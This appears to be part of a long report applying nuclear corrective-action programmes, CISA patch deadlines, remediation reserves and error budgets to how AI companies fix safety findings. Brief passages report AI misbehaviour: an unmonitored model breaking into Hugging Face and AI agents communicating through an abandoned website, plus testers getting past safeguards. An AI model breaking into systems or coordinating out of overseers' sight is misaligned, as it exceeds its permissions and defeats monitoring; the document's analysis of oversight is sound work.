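Nuclear plants have a more demanding system, in which filing a report starts a process that somebody has to finish. Its legal basis is Criterion XVI of a 1970 US regulation, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*. Operators must promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures, defective equipment and departures from the specification. If a problem is significant, they must also find its cause, prevent it from happening again and report all this to the appropriate managers.

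Criterion XVI is only three sentences long, and it doesn't mention an owner, a due date or a ranking. The industry filled in these details with corrective action programmes, which record every reported problem, rank it, assign it and track it to closure. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Corrective Action Processes for New Nuclear Power Plants During Construction* (2010), a draft guide to meeting the rule, describes a version for building sites. Programmes at operating plants work in much the same way:

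1. **Reporting.** Anyone on the site can file a report. Staff decide whether the problem needs immediate action, such as stopping work that it might affect.
2. **Ranking.** Designated people screen the report against written criteria. They consider the possible effect on public health, what would happen if the problem recurred, and whether other equipment might have it too.
3. **Assignment.** Managers approve a corrective action and decide how urgent it is. At an operating plant, the action normally gets a named owner and a due date.
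4. **Finding the cause.** For a significant problem, trained staff work out why it happened and how far it extends. Minor problems skip this step, because a full investigation of each one would use up the time needed for repairs.
5. **Closure.** Staff verify that the owner has completed the action. For significant problems, they also carry out an effectiveness review, which checks whether the action really stopped the problem from recurring. If it didn't, or if it is late, managers have to decide what else to do.
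6. **Looking for patterns.** Staff periodically go through the reports together, since a run of small failures can point to a serious weakness.

Suppose an AI tester reports that attackers get past a model's safeguards in one attempt out of eight. A company with only a bug list might block just the wording the tester used. A corrective action programme would also require someone to investigate why the safeguards failed and whether the company's other models share the weakness, then test the fix with new attacks of the same kind. One person would be responsible for all of this, whereas at General Motors the ignition switch problem passed from committee to committee.

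The regulation also protects the people who do the checking. It requires that they have enough authority to identify problems and verify solutions, and "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. It bars auditors from auditing areas for which they are directly responsible. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guide also makes managers responsible for providing enough resources to investigate and fix problems promptly, but does not specify where those resources come from.

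A programme that exists mainly on paper can do harm. The NIST Center for Neutron Research, a US government research reactor, had to rebuild its programme after an accident in February 2021. According to slides from NCNR (2023), staff saw the old programme as "a paperwork exercise" at best because it had failed. The centre also lacked the resources to run a programme as large as a power plant's. A small AI company would have the same difficulty, and might do better with a short list of serious findings that it closes than with a complete list it can't keep up with.

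### Davis-Besse: reported for years and never fixed

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a corrective action programme, and its staff used it. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks. During refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, workers found boric acid deposits on the lid of the reactor vessel and filed reports. By 2000 some of the deposits were rust-coloured. From 1999, rust particles also clogged the filters of radiation monitors inside the building, and staff kept replacing the filters.

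Nobody connected these signs correctly. Staff blamed the deposits on a familiar and less dangerous leak higher up. They could barely see parts of the lid, because managers had been putting off a proposal to cut better access openings since the early 1990s. In 2000 workers tried to clean the lid with hot water, but some deposits remained when the plant restarted. The plant nevertheless closed a report by stating that cleaning had removed the deposits and that an inspection had found no damage.

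In August 2001, after other plants had discovered dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for late March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down sooner, but the agency settled for a shutdown on 16 February 2002.

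A few weeks after the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a hole about 17 cm deep through the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water, and engineers had never designed it to do that. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water.

FirstEnergy's own investigation blamed management's focus on production, combined with doing only the minimum that regulations required. The NRC's inspector general concluded that financial concerns had also influenced the regulator, which let the plant run past December largely to limit FirstEnergy's losses. The plant then stayed shut for two years, which cost roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity.

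Staff at Davis-Besse reported the deposits, but the plant failed to rank the problem properly, find its cause or check that it was fixed before closing it. Each failure helped the plant restart on time. Ranking the deposits as significant would have required an investigation, and an honest check before closure would have meant more days of cleaning while the plant earned nothing. Every senior manager was watching the restart date, but the condition of the lid concerned mainly a few engineers, who had to argue for more time. An AI company with a launch date could make the same mistake, even with an excellent tracking system, if the people who rank and close its findings answer to the sponsor.

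The NRC inspects these programmes from outside, which should make such a failure harder to hide. Under NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026), the procedure in force since September, inspectors look for long-standing problems that a plant has come to accept. They should also consider whether a department that reports few problems has set its threshold for reporting too high. But the main team inspection has fallen from an average of 125 hours a year to between 21 and 27. In the version published by the NRC (2023), it took about 250 hours every two years. It now takes 64 to 81 hours every three years. Inspectors also spend about 100 hours a year at each site following up individual problems.

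The regulation may soon apply to fewer plants. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, with requirements that depend on how much each component matters to safety. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commission hopes to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Deadlines for flaws that attackers already use

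Criterion XVI requires operators to correct problems "promptly" but sets no deadline, which gave Davis-Besse wide latitude over timing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has tried fixed deadlines instead. It keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its 2021 directive, *BOD 22-01*, normally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix a flaw after it entered the catalogue, or six months if the flaw dated from before 2021.

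CISA didn't grant waivers. An agency that couldn't fix a flaw in time had to take the affected machine off its network until the fix was ready. This rule matters as much as the deadline because it gives the people who depend on the system a strong reason to find staff for the fix. With an ordinary deadline, they benefit from delay because the system keeps running while people discuss an extension. But the rule was weaker in practice. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

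The early results were good. SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA’s KEV Catalog Initiative* reports CISA's figures up to 2023. Federal agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of the listed flaws, and the number left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. Among local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which did not have to obey the directive, the number exposed that long fell by only 31%.

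An outside study supports this. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* reports that Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for weaknesses, examined more than a million organisations and found that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was in the catalogue and 621 days if it wasn't. Some of this gap would exist without a catalogue, because people hurry to fix flaws that criminals are using. It is more informative to compare organisations dealing with the same list. About 40% of those outside the federal government met CISA's deadlines, and federal agencies were 63% more likely to do so, which implies a rate of around 65%. Agencies may differ from other organisations in other ways, but the deadlines seem to have sped up their fixes.

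Two weeks was still slow compared with the attackers. By CISA's own figures, half of the flaws that attackers use come under attack within two days of disclosure. In June 2026 it replaced the directive with CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which ranks each flaw by four questions:

- Can anyone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
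- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

If every answer indicates the highest risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Low-risk flaws can wait for the next upgrade. At one large agency, 1% of flaws had the three-day deadline and 60% could wait, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could work that fast. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines.

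AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* describes deadlines that came with no money, for agencies that had recently lost staff and funding. CISA said the agencies would manage, partly because deferring minor flaws would free up time. That may be right, but it also shows that a deadline without money moves some fixes up the queue and pushes others back. Although such a deadline can also expose waste or shame a manager into finding staff, it can't by itself increase the number of fixes an organisation is able to make.

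Recent figures suggest that many organisations have reached that limit. Verizon's annual study covered more than 13,000 organisations, most of which are not bound by CISA's orders. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that they fully fixed 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median number of these flaws that an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16. As a rough check, 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, so the typical organisation may have fixed as many flaws as before and fallen behind because it had more to fix.

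CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only if there is a clear way to deal with it, usually an update from the software's maker. An AI company setting deadlines would often lack that advantage, because its testers may report a danger that nobody yet knows how to remove. A deadline can still require the company to decide whether to fix the flaw, switch off the feature or hold the launch. The deadline should also take account of the release date, because a 30-day deadline for a flaw found three weeks before a launch would expire nine days after customers got the product.

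### The arithmetic of a backlog

In a hypothetical example, an AI company's testers report 50 serious findings a month, and its engineers can fix 30. The queue grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. If the engineers take findings in order, a tester who reports one at the end of the year will wait eight months for a fix.

More generally, if *a* findings arrive each month and the company can fix *c* of them, then after *t* months

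queue = (*a* − *c*) × *t*

wait for a new finding = (*a* − *c*) × *t* ÷ *c*

The wait keeps growing for as long as *a* is larger than *c*. After two years it would be 16 months.

Now suppose the company tells its engineers to fix every serious finding within 90 days. They meet the deadline at first, but after four and a half months the queue reaches 90, which is three months' work, and from then on every new finding will be fixed late. The engineers could improve the figures by giving up on findings that are already late, but they still couldn't fix more than 60% of what comes in. Managers may conclude from the missed deadlines that the engineers are careless, even though the engineers could never have fixed every finding on time.

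Ranking helps a great deal, even if the number of fixes stays the same. Suppose 10 of the 50 monthly findings are urgent, with an expected harm of $10 million each, and the other 40 are ordinary, with an expected harm of $1 million each.

| Policy | Fixes a month | Queue after a year | Wait for a new urgent finding | Wait for a new ordinary finding | Expected harm in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
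| In order of arrival | 30 | 240 | 8 months | 8 months | $672 million |
| Urgent first | 30 | 240 | Under a month | 12 months | $240 million |
| Urgent first | 40 | 120 | Under a month | 4 months | $120 million |
| Either order | 50 | None | Under a month | Under a month | Close to zero |

Fixing urgent findings first removes almost two thirds of the expected harm at no cost. But the queue is just as long, and the wait for an ordinary finding rises from eight months to a year. A tester who mostly finds ordinary flaws will wait longer for fixes, and may reasonably decide that reporting them is futile. Some of those flaws will also turn out to have been urgent, like the deposits at Davis-Besse, which looked routine for years.

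Ranking works only if most findings are not urgent. If testers learn that only urgent findings get fixed, they will be tempted to call more findings urgent. If urgent findings rose to 35 a month, the urgent queue would grow by five a month and reach 60 after a year, which is a two-month wait. The engineers would never get to an ordinary finding. This is a good reason to have a group rank findings by written criteria, as nuclear plants do.

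Adding engineers shortens the wait for everyone. Raising capacity by a third, from 30 to 40 fixes a month, halves the queue and cuts the wait for an ordinary finding from a year to four months. The timing also matters. If the company waits a year and then raises its capacity to 50, the queue stops growing but stays at 240, and a new finding still waits almost five months. Even at 60 fixes a month, clearing the backlog would take another two years. If the company cleared all 240 in a one-off effort but then went back to 30 fixes a month, the queue would be just as long again a year later.

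Waiting saves little money, because most of the fixes still have to happen. The company needs the same 240 extra fixes whether it keeps up during the first year or catches up afterwards, and if it waits, it carries the risk until it catches up. The one real saving is that some findings expire when the company retires a model. Others will reappear in the next model, which engineers often build with the same methods.

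The company can also reduce the number of new findings. If 20 of the 50 come from a few shared causes, removing those causes would stop the queue growing without the company having to make more fixes. This is the practical reason for the cause analysis in a nuclear programme. But the analysis takes time from the same engineers who make the fixes, so the queue would probably grow faster for the first few months. A company that is already behind may never feel able to start unless it has set aside money or staff in advance.

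### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Computer security provides a large-scale example. Qualys, which sells tools for managing software flaws, gave Verizon more than a billion records of fixes to flaws in CISA's catalogue. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the number of instances to fix rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million.

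The number of open instances rose about sixfold, from 31 million to 184 million, even though their share of the work fell from 45% to 35%. Attackers can use any instance that is still open, so a manager who looked only at the percentage might miss the increased risk.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data come from before the sharp rise in AI-assisted searching for flaws. Organisations were therefore already behind when the new findings began to arrive.

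The volunteers who maintain free software noticed the change early. curl, a program for transferring data, has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes on daniel.haxx.se that the project first received many worthless AI-written reports and closed its bug bounty. Since about March 2026 the problem has been good reports, a situation Stenberg calls "high quality chaos". Good reports are better for security, but they make more work because maintainers have to fix the problems they describe, whereas they can discard a worthless report after checking it.

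The Internet Bug Bounty had the same problem on a larger scale. Software companies had funded it since 2012 to reward people who found flaws in widely used free software, and it had paid out more than $1.5 million. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that 80% of payouts went to discoveries and 20% supported fixes. If the $1.5 million covers both, fixes received about $300,000 over some 14 years, shared among many projects. In 2026 the programme stopped taking submissions. HackerOne, which runs it, said that AI was increasing the discovery of flaws and had upset the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them.

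The old split made sense while flaws were hard to find and volunteers could fix them in their spare time. Suppose finding a flaw costs $4,000 and fixing it costs $1,000. A $100,000 fund that spends 80% on finding then pays for 20 findings and 20 fixes. If AI cuts the cost of finding a flaw to $250, the same split pays for 320 findings but still only 20 fixes. To pay for equal numbers, the fund would have to spend 20% on finding and 80% on fixing, which would cover 80 of each.

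Stopping the rewards altogether is a cruder remedy. Node.js, a volunteer project that many websites depend on, had to pause its bounty when its funding stopped, because it has no budget of its own. Fewer people may now look for flaws in it, but the flaws remain, and attackers can also use AI to find them. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes the backlog behind these closures as demand for repairs outgrowing the capacity to make them, so on that view the money is best spent on more repairs.

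AI can also write fixes, and Abbasi argues that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys has products to sell for this, but part of the argument holds. If AI doubled both numbers in the earlier example, to 100 findings and 60 fixes a month, the queue would reach 480 in a year and a new finding would still wait eight months. Fixing has to speed up more than finding does. That could be difficult, because a person can often confirm a flaw in an afternoon by reproducing it, but whoever checks a fix also has to make sure it hasn't broken anything else. Fixing an AI model may require more training and another round of tests.

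### What outsiders can see at AI companies

On 9 September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that makes recommendations to its board. Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company or the board had rejected any of these recommendations or failed to carry them out, and if so, which. He set a deadline of 24 September.

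The question is about the part of the process that companies describe least. A company can have good reason to reject a recommendation, since some advice is wrong and some fixes cost more than the harm they would prevent. An answer of "none" could mean that OpenAI does everything its committee asks, or that the committee asks only for what it expects to get. A list of the recommendations, with the decision, reason and completion date for each, would be much more informative than the number rejected.

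Other questions in the letter concern steps that a nuclear plant would have to take. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the site to communicate. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June and cut off access. If so, OpenAI corrected the immediate problem, but a corrective action programme would also have required someone to find out how the agents could post there and whether they were using other sites. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had learned that the agents might be using other sites.

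The letter also quotes a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. One employee's remark doesn't establish how serious those incidents were. But the search for patterns is meant to catch a series of similar near misses, and such a series should lead to a cause analysis before a similar incident reaches another company's systems.

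AI companies publish a lot about the tests they run before releasing a model, but outsiders have no comparable regular figures on how many serious findings are open, how old they are or how many the company has decided not to fix. The public doesn't see the updates that California's SB 53 requires.

Aviation offers a model for publishing safety recommendations and the responses to them. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. It publishes each recommendation with the current status of the response, such as "Open—Unacceptable Response", so the public can see when a regulator or company refuses. The Department of Transportation has to reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses.

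Publishing less than this would still be useful. Each quarter, an AI company could give the number of serious findings opened and closed, the age of the oldest one still open, the number past their deadline and the number it had accepted without a fix. None of these figures would help an attacker. The company's lawyers might object to a public record of unfixed risks, and readers might wrongly take a high number of findings as a sign of bad engineering. The age of the findings is harder to misread. If a company was opening 50 findings a month and closing 30, readers, including testers deciding whether to report another, could work out how the wait for a fix was growing without knowing what any of the findings were.

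## Setting aside money and launch time before a risk is found

The queue of unfixed findings at an AI company keeps growing until someone pays for more fixes. Who pays also affects how people behave long before a tester finds anything, because sponsors and testers can usually guess whose budget the fix will come from.

In the running example, a flaw has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, of which the sponsor's unit would bear about a tenth. The fix costs $3 million, plus $40 million for the delay, so the company's expected gain is $57 million, but the unit's expected loss is $33 million.

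### Three ways to pay for the same fix

The company could leave the sponsor to fund the fix. It could draw on a central remediation reserve, which is money, staff or computing power set aside before anyone knows what fixes will be needed. Or it could charge every launch a levy that goes into such a reserve.

| Who pays | Result for the sponsor's unit of fixing the flaw | Result for the company | What the unit pays if its product has no flaw |
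|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | −$33 million | +$57 million | Nothing |
| Central reserve | +$10 million | +$57 million | Nothing |
| Levy on every launch | +$10 million | +$57 million | The levy |

With a reserve, the unit no longer pays the $3 million. The company also adjusts the sponsor's targets for the $40 million delay, for instance by calculating bonuses as if the product had launched on time. The unit then keeps its $10 million share of the avoided harm and loses nothing. A levy gives the same result, because the unit pays it before the tester finds the flaw, and launching anyway wouldn't get the money back.

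The company still bears the full $43 million under every rule. A reserve helps the company only by giving a sponsor who would have resisted the fix a reason to accept it.

Adjusting the launch targets matters far more than paying for the repair. If the reserve covered the $3 million repair but the delay still counted against the sponsor, the unit would lose $30 million instead of $33 million, and the sponsor would probably still refuse.

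A levy differs from a central reserve mainly in its effect on which products get built. If a flaw like this one were found in one launch in five, a levy of $8.6 million per launch would on average cover both the repairs and the delays. A product expected to earn only $5 million would not go ahead, which is the right outcome if launches like it bring an average of $8.6 million in safety costs. With a central reserve, the same product looks profitable to its sponsor because another budget covers the cost of its flaws. But a flat levy overcharges a small update and undercharges a new frontier model, so the company would need different rates for different kinds of launch.

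Making fixes free to a unit also gives it a reason to request fixes that cost the company more than they save. If the chance of disaster were 1% instead of 5%, the fix would cost $43 million and avoid only $20 million of expected harm, so the company should leave the flaw alone. The sponsor's unit would still gain $2 million from fixing it. Someone accountable for the reserve must therefore be able to refuse requests.

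The company could instead charge the unit the same share of the fix's cost as it bears of the harm. A unit that bears a tenth of the harm would pay $4.3 million of the $43 million and come out $5.7 million ahead. It would want a fix whenever the chance of disaster was above 2.15%, which is when the company should want one. Nobody knows the unit's share of the harm very precisely, but a rough match is much better than charging the unit everything or nothing.

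### Do free fixes encourage careless work?

The obvious objection is that a team will make more mistakes if it never loses money or launch time because of them. Economists call this moral hazard, and the running example shows that it can be serious.

Suppose that a unit can spend $500,000 on more careful development, which cuts the chance of a flaw like this one from 30% to 10%. Testing finds every flaw, and the sponsor decides whether to fix it. (These figures are invented too.)

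| Rule | What a flaw costs the unit | What careful work saves the unit | What the unit does | Average cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor pays everything | $10 million (launches with the flaw) | $2 million | Works carefully, fixes nothing | $10.5 million |
| Reserve pays everything | Nothing | Nothing | Works carelessly, fixes everything | $12.9 million |
| Unit pays a tenth | $4.3 million | $860,000 | Works carefully, fixes everything | $4.8 million |

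Here the free fixes leave the company worse off than it would be with no reserve, because careful work is cheap and very effective and the unit cares only about its own accounts. If the engineers worked carefully out of professional pride, the company's average cost with a fully funded reserve would also be $4.8 million.

Moral hazard matters less when a team can't do much to prevent the flaw. If careful work cut the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 28%, no unit would pay $500,000 for it under any of these rules. The company would then lose $30 million on average when the sponsor paid, and $12.9 million with a free reserve. Dangerous capabilities in AI models often seem to be like this. A model that gets better at writing software will tend to get better at breaking into it, however careful its developers are. Other flaws, such as a forgotten internet connection in a test environment, are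 much easier to prevent.

Making the sponsor pay is also a poor way to punish carelessness, because the sponsor pays only for flaws that somebody reports. A careless sponsor can pay less by making better products or by discouraging testers, and discouraging testers is usually quicker.

### A levy that depends on a team's record

Insurers deal with moral hazard partly through experience rating, which means basing a customer's premium on past claims. A factory with many injuries pays more for workers' compensation insurance, and a driver with several accidents pays more for car insurance.

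Under experience rating, drivers sometimes pay for small repairs themselves to keep a no-claims discount, a habit actuaries call "bonus hunger". If a company raised a team's levy for every safety finding, teams would likewise leave some findings unreported, and an unreported flaw in an AI model is much worse than minor unreported damage to a car.

A better levy would rise for risks that a team missed or hid, but not for those it reported. No AI company is known to charge its teams in this way, so the design below is an inference from how insurance works:

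- Every launch pays a standard rate for its type.
- A risk that the team or its testers report does not change the rate, even if they find it after release.
- A serious risk that comes to light in some other way, such as an accident, an audit or an outside researcher's report, raises the team's rate for the next few launches.
- The rate rises further if records show that the team knew.

The levy has to rise for missed risks as well as hidden ones. If only hiding a risk raised it, teams could keep their rate low by not looking, like the factory owner who avoided an environmental audit. The levy should not rise for risks a team itself finds after release, because a team that paid more for discovering its own old mistakes would stop checking.

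The increase might have to be very large. Suppose the company covers the repair but adjusts the sponsor's targets for only half of the delay. Reporting the flaw then costs the unit $20 million in missed targets and saves it $10 million in avoided harm, a net loss of $10 million. If a quarter of hidden flaws come to light, the increase would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting worthwhile. Few companies would impose that on one of their own units. If the company adjusts the targets in full, the unit already gains from reporting, and even a small increase strengthens that incentive. The levy therefore works better alongside adjusted targets than as a replacement for them.

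Luck is another difficulty. A team with three launches may have missed nothing because it is careful or because it was fortunate. Insurers handle this by giving a small customer's own record little weight:

rate = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × average for everyone

where *Z*, the credibility factor, lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of evidence. Suppose missed risks have cost the company $1 million per launch on average, but $5 million per launch for one team. With *Z* at 0.2, that team would pay $1.8 million. Most AI teams launch too few products for *Z* to be high, so the levy would adjust slowly. It would probably work best for common flaws and say almost nothing about catastrophic ones.

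### How large projects set the size of a reserve

Builders of bridges, power stations and spacecraft have long kept contingency reserves, money set aside for problems they expect but can't yet identify. They usually list the known risks, estimate the probability and cost of each, and simulate the project thousands of times to see how the total cost varies. They then set the reserve according to how much risk of running out they will accept.

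An AI company can use the same method. Suppose it makes ten launches a year, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of needing a $3 million repair.

| Reserve | Repairs it covers | Share of years in which it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 2 | 68% |
| $9 million | 3 | 88% |
| $12 million | 4 | 97% |

The company needs two repairs in an average year, but a reserve that covers only two will run out in about one year out of three. In those years, fixes for later findings again come out of the sponsor's budget, and testers learn that getting a fix depends on reporting early in the year.

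The main advantage of a central reserve is that it needs less money than separate reserves held by each sponsor. Ten reserves of $3 million would tie up $30 million, whereas a shared reserve of $12 million would provide almost the same protection. But pooling the money works only if flaws in different products are independent. If all ten products use the same underlying model, one flaw in it could require ten repairs at once.

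NASA generally budgets its large projects to have a 70% chance of finishing within both their planned cost and their planned schedule. The project manager gets less than the full budget, and more senior managers hold the rest. This split is useful because the project manager can't quietly spend the whole reserve on ordinary overruns.

Each project's schedule needs its own spare time because, unlike money, time saved on one project can't be moved to another. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has used a rule of thumb of one month of spare time for each year spent building a spacecraft, and two months for each year spent assembling and testing it, when problems tend to show up.

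A time margin can also reduce the total cost of a fix instead of just moving it to another budget. In the example, part of the $40 million cost of delay comes from selling the product later, and part comes from breaking promises, which leads to cancelled advertising and penalties owed to customers. If broken promises account for $15 million, announcing a launch date with enough slack lowers the cost of the fix from $43 million to $28 million. The company should then fix flaws with a chance of disaster above 1.4%, instead of 2.15%.

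A reserve also needs a rule for giving money and time back, or people will find a use for whatever is left. Project managers commonly compare the remaining reserve with the remaining risks at each milestone and release the excess. This suits building projects, where many of the worst surprises, such as unexpectedly soft ground, come early. Safety testing of an AI model happens mostly near the end, so a company that released the reserve steadily would have little left when the tester found the flaw three weeks before launch. It would do better to hold most of the reserve until the tests are complete, then launch early if they find nothing.

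A reserve is probably hardest to keep after two or three quiet years. The money looks idle, and as with near misses, people tend to take a good outcome as proof that the precaution was unnecessary.

### How Google's error budget works

Google has a way to set aside launch time that runs almost automatically. An error budget is an agreed amount of failure which, once used up, stops new releases until reliability recovers. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets out the rules for an imaginary online game. They start from a service level objective, or SLO, which is the share of requests that a service aims to handle correctly. The error budget is what remains:

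error budget = 1 − SLO

A service with a target of 99.9% has a budget of 0.1%. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. If the budget is measured in time, the service may be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days.

The policy then works like this:

1. Count the failures over the preceding four weeks.
2. If they are within the budget, release new versions as usual.
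3. If they exceed it, halt all changes and releases except security fixes and emergency repairs until the service is back within its target.
4. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, investigate it and give at least one action on the root cause the highest priority. For a 43.2-minute budget, that means any outage longer than about nine minutes.
5. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of the budget in a quarter, put a fix in the next quarter's plan at the highest priority.
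6. If people disagree about the calculation or what it requires, the chief technology officer decides.

The policy also requires a team to stop building features and work on reliability if its own bug or procedural mistake pushed the service over its budget. The team may carry on with features if the cause was a company-wide network failure, or a service whose team has already frozen releases. Miscategorised errors still count if they would have pushed the service over its budget.

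This arrangement solves several problems that a safety tester faces. The sponsor agrees to the rule before anyone knows which release it will delay, so nobody has to argue that a particular flaw is worth a particular delay. An engineer who reports an outage can cite a number instead of challenging a plan. Thurgood writes that the policy is not a punishment and that it "gives teams permission to focus exclusively on reliability" when the data show a need for it. The freeze also gives engineers time for fixes, because they have fewer new features to release. According to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of outages at Google, so a freeze also removes a large source of new failures.

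Even Google allows exceptions to the rule. Google Cloud (2018) considers a major outage that uses up a whole month's budget in one day. The rule would then freeze releases for a month if followed strictly, which "may not be acceptable", so Google Cloud suggests that the team at least slow its releases drastically. In another set of worked scenarios, Google Cloud describes a service that loses half its budget to routine background errors, which would leave only about 22 minutes a month for anything unusual. There the reliability engineers block releases once the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the root cause. These examples suggest that Google expected to need judgement for large, unusual failures.

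An error budget doesn't suit catastrophes, which are the extreme case of a large, unusual failure. Online services fail thousands of times a month, so engineers can see the budget running down and act before it is gone. But the first catastrophe uses up the whole budget, and by then the harm is done. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. A company that accepts one catastrophe in 1,000 launches would need about 3,000 launches in a row without one to be 95% confident of meeting that standard. At ten launches a year, that would take 300 years.

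An AI company can still set a budget for frequent failures that make a catastrophe more likely. It could require monitors to cover 99.9% of the runs in which a model uses tools. With a million such runs a month, 1,000 could go unmonitored before new training had to stop. But OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and a simple count would give its runs the same weight as any others. The most dangerous models need a budget of zero, or a rule triggered by a single warning sign, such as OpenAI's instruction to pause an activity if staff can't rule out a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

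### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

An error budget works only if people keep to it even when that is difficult. The best-known promise of resources for AI safety was much vaguer than Google's example policy, and the team it was meant to support reportedly got very little.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem, where "compute" means computing power. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute.

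The promise covered 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is much less than 20% of whatever it would have later. It also left the timing open. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The difference is large if the company is growing. Suppose its total computing power doubled every year, starting from the amount it had in July 2023:

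| Year | 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 1% for three years, then 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the current total | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

All three columns fit the announcement's wording at least loosely, and a researcher who joined the team in its first year could have expected anything from 1% to 20%.

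Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn anonymously that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. Its computing power came out of OpenAI's ordinary allocation, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 that month. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

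The sources disagreed about the reason for the shortage. Five told Kahn that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman then returned. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. Several of these people may have had grievances, but they put their jobs or shares at risk by talking, and their accounts match Leike's.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. That summer, after five senators asked about its safety practices, it told them it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It said the promise had always covered safety work across the company, rather than one team.

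That reading has some support, since OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent AI, and described this work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting ordinary product safety towards the 20% would be a very loose interpretation of the promise. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still keep the literal promise, although the team central to it no longer exists.

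The pledge was for research, not for fixing findings, but a remediation reserve could fail in the same way. The team had no computing power of its own. It had to ask managers who also had to supply OpenAI's other projects from the same chips, and Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. A reserve is supposed to work without a powerful advocate. A promise like this one would be of little use unless it set a fixed amount for each quarter and named someone outside the product teams who could release it. Publishing how much of it staff had used would let outsiders check. If OpenAI had promised its safety researchers a set number of chip-hours every quarter, both sides would have known by October 2023 whether it was keeping the promise.

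### What the current safety frameworks promise

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks contain much more about the safeguards a dangerous model needs than about the resources for building them.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development, according to The Decoder. OpenAI says staff describe these safeguards in dedicated reports for the Safety Advisory Group. The rules set aside launch time because a model that reaches a threshold has to wait. But they cover only three areas of capability, including biological and chemical dangers, and set aside no time for ordinary flaws outside those areas.

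Fortune (2025) reported that under the version published in April 2025, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A sponsor facing a long delay could therefore benefit from a rival's launch.

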